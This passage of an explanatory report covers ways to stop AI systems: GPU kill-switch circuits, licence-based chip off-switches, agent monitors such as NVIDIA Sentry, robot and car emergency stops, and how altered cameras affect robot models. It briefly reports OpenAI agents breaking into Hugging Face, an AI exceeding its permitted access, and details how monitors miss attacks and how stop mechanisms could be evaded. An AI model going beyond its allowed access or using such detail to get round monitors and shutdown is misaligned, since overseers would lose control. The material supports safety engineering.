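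1. **Trigger.** A trusted monitor outside the AI system decides that the GPU should stop, and prepares a 64-byte message. The circuit watches the data that the GPU writes to memory and picks the message out. Neither the operating system nor the model can see that it is watching.
2. **Check.** The circuit stores a secret key. Only someone with the same key can produce a message that passes its test, which uses a standard encryption method called ChaCha20-Poly1305. A counter lets the circuit reject copies of old messages, so an attacker who has recorded one genuine trigger cannot send it again.
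3. **Action.** If the message is genuine, the circuit disables the GPU's computation or slows it down. It has no software interface through which a program could bypass it.

Forzani wrote the circuit in the kind of code engineers use to design chips, and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones and switched the restriction on and off correctly. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at a billion cycles a second. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the time Nourai and Bastani's GPUs needed to produce one token. The security logic would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Speed and chip area are therefore not much of an obstacle, but testing chip code on these designs is still very different from testing a data-centre accelerator running a large model.

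Getting the trigger to the circuit is harder. Software that recognised the message could block it on the way, which is presumably why Forzani also tried hiding it in ordinary sentences. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, and in this scheme those numbers carry the trigger, so recovering it takes a full run of the model. The disguise was weak because a statistical test of how predictable the wording was could pick out the sentences, and decoding them looked different from normal inference.

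A circuit can also slow a model instead of stopping it. In *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis, Malek (2026) used a simulator to find which parts of a GPU's memory system reduce performance most when removed. Malek then designed a mechanism that switches off banks of shared memory while the GPU runs, which leaves the cores with less data to work on.

However fast a stop circuit is, a person or an automatic system must still trigger it. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. That is about a billion times longer than Forzani's circuit takes to check a message. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, but this would depend on a monitor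 detecting them. For a report on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

Ho argued for hardware controls in his 2025 talk. He said that most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can unplug it. He called the models "devious" and said that, as a hardware engineer, he wanted to make sure, though he didn't say that people could no longer unplug the hardware. He proposed real-time kill switches in the orchestration fabric, the layer that coordinates work across a cluster, along with chips that detect unusual patterns of computation and memory use. A switch in that layer could stop every replica in a cluster at once, which would suit the large systems Ho had in mind. However, orchestration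 is usually software, so the switch would need its own hardware to meet his objection. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which came from the hardware programme that Ho leads. The announcement covers speed, efficiency and cost, but doesn't mention a stop circuit.

NVIDIA's product Sentry applies a related idea by monitoring agents from a separate processor. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a chip that handles a server's network traffic and sits on the agent's only path to the model. Sentry decrypts the agent's requests, checks them against the operator's rules and inspects the memory in which the agent is running. If the agent tries to get past its software restrictions, Sentry can quarantine and stop it, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. NVIDIA advertises containment "within milliseconds",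 but neither its introduction to Sentry nor Help Net Security's article cites a test to support this. Sentry is itself software, though it runs where the agent should be unable to reach it. Cutting an agent off from its model also does not by itself stop jobs the agent has started elsewhere.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

A stop message works only if it reaches the chip, and the chip's owner can block it. A smuggler, for instance, could keep the chips offline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore treats an expiring licence as the only reliable way to switch chips off remotely. The chip needs regular permission to keep working, and it stops when that permission runs out, even if the reason is that a renewal never arrived.

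The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences for data-centre AI chips in January 2024. That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described a version in which a chip would not work without a current licence from a regulator. Manufacturers could deliver it as an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Existing chips could potentially support it within a year if they had certain fairly common security features.

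A skilled attacker with physical access to a chip may need to defeat only one mechanism to bypass firmware controls. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip instead. Each circuit keeps an allowance of operations, which is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the circuit generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a private key. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing a small but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip, which makes the chip's results useless.

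The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. The circuits would also take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them on an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion, would use

10,000 × 40,000 = 400,000,000 transistors, or 0.5% of the chip.

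To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the working parts beside them.

Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users, but a chip could then also run for days after the issuer decided to stop it. In an emergency, someone would still have to cut the power. On Petrie's chips, a power cut would also reset every allowance to zero, so the owner would need new licences before the model could run again.

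Ansari says nobody has built a working prototype of these off-switches and rates them as needing research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread. A milder scheme would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance.

Lawmakers in the United States are closer to requiring location tracking for advanced AI chips than a way to switch them off. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of these chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved adding the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to pass, according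 to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House of Representatives, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

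### The switch as a target

If a regulator can switch off thousands of chips remotely, an attacker who takes over the regulator's system may be able to do the same. NVIDIA made this objection in August 2025, after China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged remote kill switch in the company's H20 chips. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes the dispute. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, but the objection could still be valid.

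NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers". The company points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker could do great harm by disabling them. It argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can bring down a system, and that a kill switch creates a permanent single point of failure in the hardware. It also rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional software that the owner controls. Sentry is consistent with this position because the customer who owns the equipment sets Sentry's rules.

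NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found basic flaws that could have let others tamper with it. CNAS had argued in its 2024 proposal that licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. That December, it offered a counterexample in Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, which helps deter theft. The Secure Enclave is good evidence that people will accept restrictive hardware when it protects them, but weaker evidence that they would accept a switch that an outside authority could use against the owner. Openness is also not enough by itself, since the Clipper Chip was not secret.

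Petrie considers several threats to the licensing system. A thief with the private keys could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the off-switch but would not stop anyone's chips. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage. Destroying every copy of the keys would be worse because the chips could never get another licence, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If somebody cut the network, staff could send licences by satellite or carry them in on a storage device. If mathematicians broke the signature method, a key fixed in the chip's wiring could not be replaced, so Petrie would mix circuits that use different methods, including some that use no cryptography.

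In theory, these measures answer much of NVIDIA's technical objection. With thousands of separate circuits, no single fault on the chip can open the lock. But all the circuits depend on one licensing system, and an attacker who kept it offline for longer than the licences last would stop every chip that relied on it.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many countries would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could switch off. One proposal is to require all, or a majority, of a group of governments to approve licences. If five governments all had to agree, an attacker would need five keys to forge a licence, but a single government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. With a majority rule, it would take three governments to issue a licence and three to block one.

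## Stopping a robot or vehicle safely

A server stays where it is when it loses power, but a robot arm may drop a heavy part on somebody's hands, and a walking robot may fall mid-step. Engineers therefore choose how a moving machine stops as well as how to trigger the stop. They sort stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power.

### The three stop categories

Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines the categories for the company's factory arms:

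- **Category 0** removes power from the robot immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the arm slows down along its planned path, and removes it once the arm is still.
- **Category 2** slows the arm under control and leaves the power on. A safety controller checks that the arm stays in place.

Suppose an arm is moving a sheet of glass between two posts. A category 0 stop might swing the glass into one of them. A category 1 stop would keep the glass on its path, but only if the controller and motors still work well enough to follow that path.

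None of the three necessarily stops the AI model. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), an early edition of the International Organization for Standardization's emergency stop standard, describes removing power from the parts that cause movement, for example by switching off an electric motor, disengaging a clutch or blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram. The computer that runs the model can stay on throughout. The table shows a typical arrangement, though designs vary.

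| Part | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Off at once | Off once the arm is still | On, holding the arm in place |
| Brakes | Stop the arm | Hold the arm after it has stopped | Often released |
| Safety controller | On | On | On, checking for movement |
| Cameras and main computer | Usually on | Usually on | Usually on |
| AI model | Can keep computing, but cannot move the arm | The same, once the power is off | Can keep computing; the safety controller must stop it from moving the arm |

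If the model keeps running after the robot is stopped, it will still receive pictures of the motionless arm and may still produce actions. Its queue may also hold actions from before the stop, when the arm or the people around it were somewhere else, so whoever restarts the robot should clear the queue first. Stopping the model takes a separate step, such as ending its program or switching off its computer. If the model runs in a distant data centre, a button on the robot may not affect it.

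The 1996 edition allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* also rules out category 2, which leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set them moving again. The article gives the example of a machine that handles sheet material under tension. A category 1 stop is better there, because cutting the power abruptly leaves the sheet taut and may tear it. In a fire, category 0 is right, because people need to leave at once.

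### Why the emergency stop has its own wiring

People often press an emergency stop because the computer that plans the movements has gone wrong. If the signal had to pass through that computer, the button might fail when somebody needed it. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* therefore requires every robot system to have an emergency stop that is independent of its protective stop, which a sensor triggers when, for instance, a person walks into the robot's work area.

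*Safety manual for robot*, a manual from the robot maker ABB hosted on ManualsLib, describes the usual connection, in which stop signals enter the robot's controller through dedicated safety inputs or safety protocols. A sensor that detects people can connect directly to one of these inputs and trigger a stop without the AI model taking part in the decision. The installer can choose a category 0 or category 1 stop for the sensor. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes limiting devices that also work independently of the robot's control program and stop a robot when it reaches the edge of its permitted space.

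The button is deliberately simple. Under the 1996 standard, pressing it has to force the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. The button then latches, so the stop command lasts after the person lets go. Some long machines have a rope that workers can pull from anywhere along it, and if the rope breaks, the machine normally has to stop by itself. A broken rope then causes an unwanted stop, which is annoying but much safer than a rope that fails to stop the machine. Universal Robots also describes a safety design in which no single fault can disable the stop. Engineers call this design "Category 3", which is unrelated to the stop categories.

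ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015) requires an emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode and to stay in effect until a person resets it. Resetting must not start the machine. The stop also has to leave other protections working, such as equipment for freeing a trapped person, so some parts may need to stay on. For example, switching off a magnet that holds a spinning piece of metal could throw the metal across the room.

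The standard also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that anyone who sees something wrong can press the button without first considering what the stop will do. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor but is much harder to achieve with a robot that stands on two legs.

### Why a balancing robot falls

A two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) present the findings of a study group on humanoid robots at the engineering body IEEE. They note that a fixed robot arm is conventionally considered safe when every joint is braked and the power is off, but that a humanoid in the same state may not be. Even with its joints locked, a humanoid will topple if its centre of mass is not above its feet, so the group advises people to assume that any locked pose is unstable.

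Simple physics gives an idea of the danger. A robot with a mass of 70 kg, whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m as it falls, releases

70 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 550 joules.

A 5.6 kg weight dropped from a height of 10 metres would release about the same energy. How much of it reaches a person depends on how the robot falls. If it toppled like a stiff, uniform pole 1.6 m long, its top would hit the floor at about 25 km/h. From a lean of five degrees, the fall would take a little over a second, leaving somebody beside it very little time to move. A robot that folds at the knees would land more gently because its joints would absorb some of the energy.

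The example is close to the average humanoid, which Prather and Keller put at 163 cm tall and 66 kg. Some are approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. At that weight, the same drop would involve about 700 joules.

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that a category 0 stop can be more dangerous than whatever prompted it, because a walking robot without power can't catch itself or lower itself gently. He wants robots to slow down, change route or pause in most situations, and to use a full emergency stop only in the worst ones. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controllers for this kind of graded response, so he has a commercial interest. His point about falling doesn't depend on that interest, and the IEEE group reached the same conclusion.

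Manufacturers have tried several ways round the problem:

- Neura Robotics makes a two-legged, 176-pound (80 kg) robot. Its founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This should keep most of the fall within a small area, though somebody right beside the robot could still get hurt.
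- Dexmate avoids the fall by putting its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low down in the base.
- Agility's Digit 5 stops or sits down when people come too close, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A robot that is already sitting has much less far to fall if it then loses power.

A humanoid needs working motors, sensors and balance software to sit down, which weakens the case for keeping the stop separate from the computer. A simple circuit can cut the power to an arm whatever the arm is doing, but it can't make a humanoid sit. Agility describes the mechanism behind Digit 5's responses as software-based. In Figure's humanoid, the learned network that handles balance would probably have to stay on during a controlled stop. Engineers can still separate the balance software from the model that chooses the robot's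 tasks and run it on its own processor with its own sensors, but they then have to show that the balance software works.

According to Prather and Keller, no standard method exists for testing this. Engineers usually rate safety equipment by how likely it is to fail dangerously in an hour of use. That suits a relay or a sensor, which either works or doesn't. But a robot can lose its footing on an oily floor even when its balance controller works as designed. The group suggests a range of tests in which people push the robot, load it unevenly or make it fall on purpose, and record how it recovers. It also warns that nobody can test every combination of task and surroundings, and that good test results may not carry over to real work.

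Until somebody can show that a robot will stay upright, the safest assumption is that it might fall in any direction. One of the group's examples is a circle around the robot with a radius equal to its height. For a robot 163 cm tall, that would be

π × 1.63² ≈ 8.3 square metres.

The area would stretch in the direction of travel when the robot walks. If a person came near, the robot could stand still with both feet down and lean so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. This would be harder with people on both sides. The group offers the circle as an example of a possible rule, not as a recommended safe distance.

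Agility's customers had to give earlier Digits more room than that. The company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complained that a warehouse could not put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but the older models had to stay behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how safely they stop beside people. Makers also told Mint that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid, but this is only weak reassurance because so few of the robots work near people.

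### One robot's emergency stop

Four legs make a robot less likely to fall when it is stopped, but it still can. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* covers the RBQ, a four-legged robot with an emergency stop button on its rear. Pressing the button puts every joint into "high damping". The legs then resist being pushed but no longer respond to commands, so the robot may sink to the floor.

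The emergency button in the robot's app instead cuts the power to all the motors, and the legs do not lock afterwards. On stairs, a slope or a slippery floor, the robot can slide, roll or keep moving under its own momentum. Rainbow Robotics tells people to check the floor and the robot's posture before they approach, and to come from a safe direction. Someone used to one of these buttons could easily be surprised by what the other does.

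Users should allow up to about 1 metre for the robot to stop on flat ground, and more on a slope or uneven floor. A person who presses the rear button is within that distance, though probably not in the robot's path if it is walking forwards. The robot can also stop or cut its own motor power when it detects a fall, runs low on battery or receives a stop command from the app.

Rainbow Robotics tells people to press the button immediately if they see abnormal movement or a risk of collision. It also warns them not to use it for everyday stops, because repeated use can add risk when the robot loses controlled stability. The advice is sensible for a walking robot, but it means users have to think about the consequences of pressing the button, which the ISO standard is meant to spare them.

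### A standard for robots that balance

In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told an industry conference that humanoids lacked even the basic red button that stops a robot. Agility hoped to sell a humanoid, but Tech Briefs (2025) also quotes Wise as saying that no humanoid could yet safely share a space with people.

MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal*, a notice from a British trade association, explains why existing standards did not fit these machines. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for personal-care robots does not cover factories.

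ISO is writing a standard to fill these gaps, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. By June 2026, it had reached the committee draft stage, at which national experts comment on the text. It applies to robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers all significant hazards when people use the robots as intended, and misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A second part will cover how sites deploy the robots.

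Novanta, a supplier that helps to write the draft, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group aims to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Such a rule might limit the harm a stopping robot can do without specifying whether it should sit, kneel or fold up. This leaves room for new designs, but inspectors would need a way to measure the outcome, and the IEEE group found that the tests for balance do not exist yet. Mint reports that ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

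The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't seem to cover robots in homes or two recent mishaps that Mint describes, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance. Home robots are closer to the subject of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revised standard that was in its final approval stage in June 2026. Prather and Keller criticised the existing version because its stability rules refer to tests for wheelchairs, which don't balance themselves or take steps.

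### Stopping a driverless car

Road vehicles are also outside ISO 25785-1. A car stays upright without power, but a stopped car can still roll, block a fire engine or drive off again while somebody is standing in front of it. Police officers or firefighters who have never seen its controls may need to stop it.

California's rules for driverless cars, as they took effect in 2018, require each company to give emergency services a written plan. The plan must explain how to contact a remote operator, who must be available whenever the car is operating. It must also explain how to recognise that the car is in autonomous mode, switch that mode off if possible, check that it is off, and move the car safely out of the road. Responders need to confirm that autonomous mode is off before they treat the car as an ordinary vehicle, because a driverless car waiting for a gap in traffic can look parked.

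In January 2023, a driverless Cruise car approached hoses that San Francisco firefighters were using at a fire. According to the city's transport agencies, the firefighters tried to keep it from driving over the hoses and stopped it only after breaking its front window. They could reach the car but had no quick, obvious way to stop it, and a telephone number is little help to someone who has seconds to act and no free hand.

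A car can also cause harm by moving again after it has stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. In machine-safety terms, this resembled a category 2 stop with nothing to keep the vehicle still.

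### Choosing a stop

An engineer has to make most of these choices in advance, because a person in an emergency should have to take only one action. The table gives reasonable starting points, but a risk assessment of the actual machine could change any of them.

| Machine and situation | Likely choice | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with good brakes, nothing in its grip | Category 0 | The arm may leave its path as it brakes |
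| Fixed arm carrying a heavy or fragile load | Category 1, with a gripper that holds without power | The load may fall or swing |
| Robot waiting briefly for a person to pass | Category 2 as a protective stop | A fault could start it moving again |
| Humanoid standing or walking near people | Sit or kneel first, then remove the power | The balance system may be what has failed |
| Driverless car at a crash | Hold still, then switch off autonomous mode | Someone may be under or in front of it |

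Loads need particular care because a machine can still hold stored energy after its power is cut. OSHA lists springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders among the places where energy remains, and warns that an arm can drop onto a worker when a hydraulic line leaks. A gripper that needs power to stay closed would drop its load in a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. A gripper held shut by a spring would keep hold of the load, but also of a trapped hand, so people nearby would need a way to release it.

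For a humanoid, the engineer could combine two stops. Pressing the button would tell the balance system to sit the robot down, and a separate timer would cut motor power a few seconds later, whether or not the robot was down. The robot would fall if the timer cut power while it was still crouching, but a longer delay would give a robot that ignored the command more time to hit somebody.

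## Changing what a machine perceives by altering its sensors

In June 2023, Tesla sent its technicians revised instructions, *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), for disconnecting the front radar on 2021 and 2022 Model S cars. The procedure takes about 11 minutes. A technician switches off the car's low-voltage power, releases the radar's connector with a long pick and caps the loose end. After reconnecting the power, the technician plugs in a laptop and changes the "forwardRadarHw" entry in the car's configuration from the radar's model name to NONE.

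The bulletin doesn't explain the last step, which is probably meant to stop the software from treating the missing radar signal as a fault. The configuration lists the parts the software should expect to find, so if the radar were still listed, the software could show warnings or switch off features. Setting the entry to NONE also leaves a record for the next technician, who might otherwise waste time looking for a broken cable.

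Unplugging the radar in customers' Teslas did not change how the cars drove, because an earlier software update had already switched their driver-assistance and safety features to camera data. The Drive's *Tesla Quietly Disconnecting Radar in Customer Cars During Service Visits* reports that technicians told one owner the car had not used its radar for over three months. At the time, the camera-only software did not allow cruise control above 85 miles per hour, and it kept the car at least two car lengths behind the vehicle in front instead of one. But unplugging the radar to restrain the car would have been what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An engineer has to find out whether the model uses a sensor before altering it.

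### What the model receives

People can alter a camera in at least five ways, and each one gives the model something different to work with.

| Change | What the model receives | What people nearby may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it | Nothing, or whatever the software substitutes, such as a black image or a copy of another camera's view | An error message, if the software checks for the camera |
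| Moving it | A clear, current picture from an unfamiliar position | The robot reaches to one side of objects |
| Covering it | A current picture that is black or partly blocked | The gripper opens and closes at the wrong moments |
| Freezing its last image | The same picture over and over while the robot moves | Normal movement at first, then growing errors |
| Delaying its signal | Genuine pictures that arrive late | The robot reaches for where an object used to be |

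Even a robot whose sensors nobody has altered acts on slightly old images. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports that an image was about 50 milliseconds old when it reached the computer. The model took another 62 milliseconds to choose its actions, and the arm took 15 more to respond. By then the image was about 127 milliseconds old, and an arm moving at half a metre a second would have travelled about 6 cm since the camera took it.

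### Black images and frozen images

A robot whose camera feed freezes can be much more dangerous than one whose feed goes black, even if both fail at their task. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two faults in two vision-language-action models, NVIDIA's GR00T and π0.5, using LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The robot had one camera facing the work area and another on its wrist. The researchers altered one camera at a time, replacing its picture with a black one or repeating the picture from the moment the fault began.

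The table gives their results for π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start of a task. Each column covers 150 attempts.

| Outcome | Cameras normal | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Pressed with over 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
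| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Share of time steps spent touching the wrong object | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |

A force of 100 newtons is about the weight of a 10 kg object. The robot touched the wrong objects slightly less often with the wrist camera black than with working cameras, probably because it made smaller movements. Freezing the scene camera was worse for speed, and π0.5 exceeded a joint limit in 85.3% of attempts.

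A black image can change the robot's direction at once, but a frozen wrist camera takes longer to have a clear effect. In the first second after the camera froze, the commands were almost identical to normal ones because the image was still nearly correct. Between about 2.5 and 4 seconds, their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one. Someone who froze the camera and watched only briefly could easily conclude that the freeze had no effect.

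The effect also depends on when the camera fails. When the wrist camera went black only after the gripper had closed on an object, π0.5 still finished 77.3% of its tasks. It dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts with a black camera and 2.0% with a frozen one, a difference of only three attempts in 150. The drop rate rose to 28.7% when the camera was black and the model also had no proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own position.

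Suh and colleagues repeated part of the test on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. With normal cameras, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials. It succeeded in nine when the scene camera was black, five when the scene camera was frozen, and none when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have. Ten trials per condition are too few for precise rates, and unlike the simulated arm, the real one did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when a camera froze. But the wrist camera mattered most both in simulation and on the real arm.

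### Missing, late and contradictory views

Which of a robot's cameras matters most depends on the model controlling it. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six models in about 196,000 simulated attempts and 200 on a real robot arm. One model, π0.5, normally completed 97% of its tasks, but only 43% without the outside camera and 2% without the wrist camera. Another, LaWAM, completed 35% without the wrist camera and 1% without the outside one. An engineer who covers one camera on an unfamiliar robot therefore can't predict how much the robot will still be able to do.

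An outdated picture can also be worse than none. When the researchers delayed, froze or replayed the outside camera's pictures, π0.5 completed 21% of its tasks, about half as many as when that camera was missing. The opposite was true for the wrist camera, as π0.5 completed 20% of its tasks with outdated pictures and 2% with none.

The researchers then altered one camera's picture so that it contradicted the other's. π0.5 completed 79% of its tasks when the two views showed different numbers of objects, 57% when one view contained an object that the other did not, and 53% when the views showed an object in different places. A wrong number of objects may leave the target in its usual place, so the robot can finish the task without determining which view is right. The 79% figure therefore does not prove that the model detected the contradiction and resolved it.

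On the real arm, a black outside camera reduced π0.5's successes from ten in ten to none on a pick-and-place task and to one on a simpler moving task. Suh and colleagues, however, found that π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials with a black scene camera. The robots and tasks were different, and proprioception may also have played a part. The version of π0.5 that they trained without proprioception failed all ten trials with the scene camera black.

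π0.5 coped perfectly with one fault. When the outside camera on the real arm lagged by one planning cycle, the model still completed the moving task ten times out of ten. On the pick-and-place task, which has more stages, the same delay left it with two. A robot that passes a short test with a delayed camera may therefore still fail at a longer job.

Longer delays can arise when the model runs on a distant server. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes tests in which a real robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box while researchers added delay to the connection. The VLASH method succeeded in all ten trials without added delay, six with 400 milliseconds and none with one second. A second design kept image processing and action generation on a computer near the robot. It still succeeded in eight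 of ten trials with a second of delay, and in seven when somebody moved the target during the reach. So slowing the network link might disable one robot but barely affect another.

*VLALagBench* (2026) separately measures two effects of slow responses on a robot. The robot may act on an outdated picture, or it may stand idle while it waits for new actions. Idling wastes time but is usually much safer, so engineers who expect delays have good reason to make the controller pause when its queue is empty.

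### Moving a camera

Moving a camera still leaves the model with a sharp, up-to-date picture, so the fault is hard to spot. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) moved the scene camera either before a simulated task or during it, when the gripper first came near the object. They ran the same 1,000 cases both ways, with identical actions up to the mid-task change.

| Model | Camera not moved | Moved before the task | Moved during the task |
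|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA almost stopped working, while HiMem-WAM performed as well with a camera that moved during the task as with one that stayed still. HiMem-WAM is a world-action model, which learns to predict both how a scene will change and which actions to take. Other world-action models in the study performed badly with altered cameras, so the model type doesn't explain HiMem-WAM's success. HiMem-WAM was also far from robust in general, losing about 40 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues moved the target or its destination instead of the camera.

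All three models did better when the camera moved during the task than when it moved beforehand, presumably because the robot had already made some progress with a familiar view. X-VLA often couldn't find its way to the object from the new viewpoint. It did better with a quarter of the original camera movement, completing 36.0% of tasks when the camera moved beforehand and 51.7% when it moved partway through.

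Real robots are also sensitive to small camera shifts. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, tested π0 on five household tasks and moved the camera in an arc around the robot's base. The average success rate fell from 63.3% to 53.3% after a shift of 5 degrees, 39.3% after 10 and 16.0% after 15.

Li and colleagues explain why. The camera shows where things are relative to the camera, but the model has to give movements relative to the robot's base. Converting one to the other requires the camera's position, which nobody gives to the model. During training it learns a fixed conversion that works for the usual position, and it goes on using that conversion after somebody moves the camera. Suppose the conversion is wrong by 15 degrees and the robot reaches for a cup 30 cm away. The gripper would end up

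2 × 30 cm × sin(7.5°) ≈ 7.8 cm

from the cup, enough to miss it or knock it over. A robot that takes new pictures on the way can correct some of this error, but each correction depends on the same faulty conversion.

Moving a wrist camera can be just as disruptive. In *Look Before You Act* (2026), repositioning it cut π0.5's average success rate from 46.3% to 11.5%. But because a wrist camera moves with the arm, the test also changed the arm's starting position, so the new view may not account for the whole drop.

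### Why a model keeps acting on a bad picture

A typical vision-language-action model turns any input it receives into movements. π0, for example, produces its next batch of actions whether the image is black or normal. The model has no output to indicate that the image is unusable unless its designers add one. A frozen image is even harder to recognise than a black one, because it looks normal and is only out of date.

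Models also rely on where things usually are, so hiding an object from a robot's cameras is a poor way to keep the robot away from it. When *LIBERO-VPro* masked the target object, π0.5 still completed 93% of its tasks, apparently by working out where to reach from the rest of the scene and from positions it had learned in training. When the paper put a different object in the target's usual place, π0.5's success rate fell to 22%, and none of the other models did better. The robots frequently went to the usual spot and touched the wrong object.

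Queued actions add to the problem. In the six models for which Zhang and colleagues had detailed records, the robot carried out an average of two to seven old actions after the scene changed and before the model received a new picture. Asking the model for new actions more often did not solve the problem. Some robots failed without carrying out any old actions, although the same model had succeeded when it started with the camera already moved.

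One experiment in *LIBERO-VPro* gave LingBot-VA, a world-action model, a single real picture at the start of each task, then replaced the camera images with the model's own predictions. It still completed 53.8% of its simulated tasks, compared with 97.0% normally. On the suite with the longest tasks, it completed only 22% because its errors built up. Most robots don't act on predicted pictures in this way, but one that did could carry on for some time after somebody unplugged its cameras.

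### Detecting the fault

A fault detector has to distinguish a frozen camera from a robot that is standing still, since both produce an unchanging picture. The detector in *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's joint positions and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should have moved. If the joints have turned but the picture has not changed, the picture is probably old.

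Yu and colleagues tested their detector on π0 in LIBERO by freezing both cameras. Without protection, the robot failed in 96.95% of 2,000 attempts. With the detector, it stopped safely in all 2,000, taking an average of two more small actions after the system detected the fault. When they removed the stopping mechanism, the robot took about 259 more actions, or roughly 13 seconds of movement at LIBERO's usual rate. The protected robot completed no tasks, but the unprotected one had completed only about 3%, so the loss seems small.

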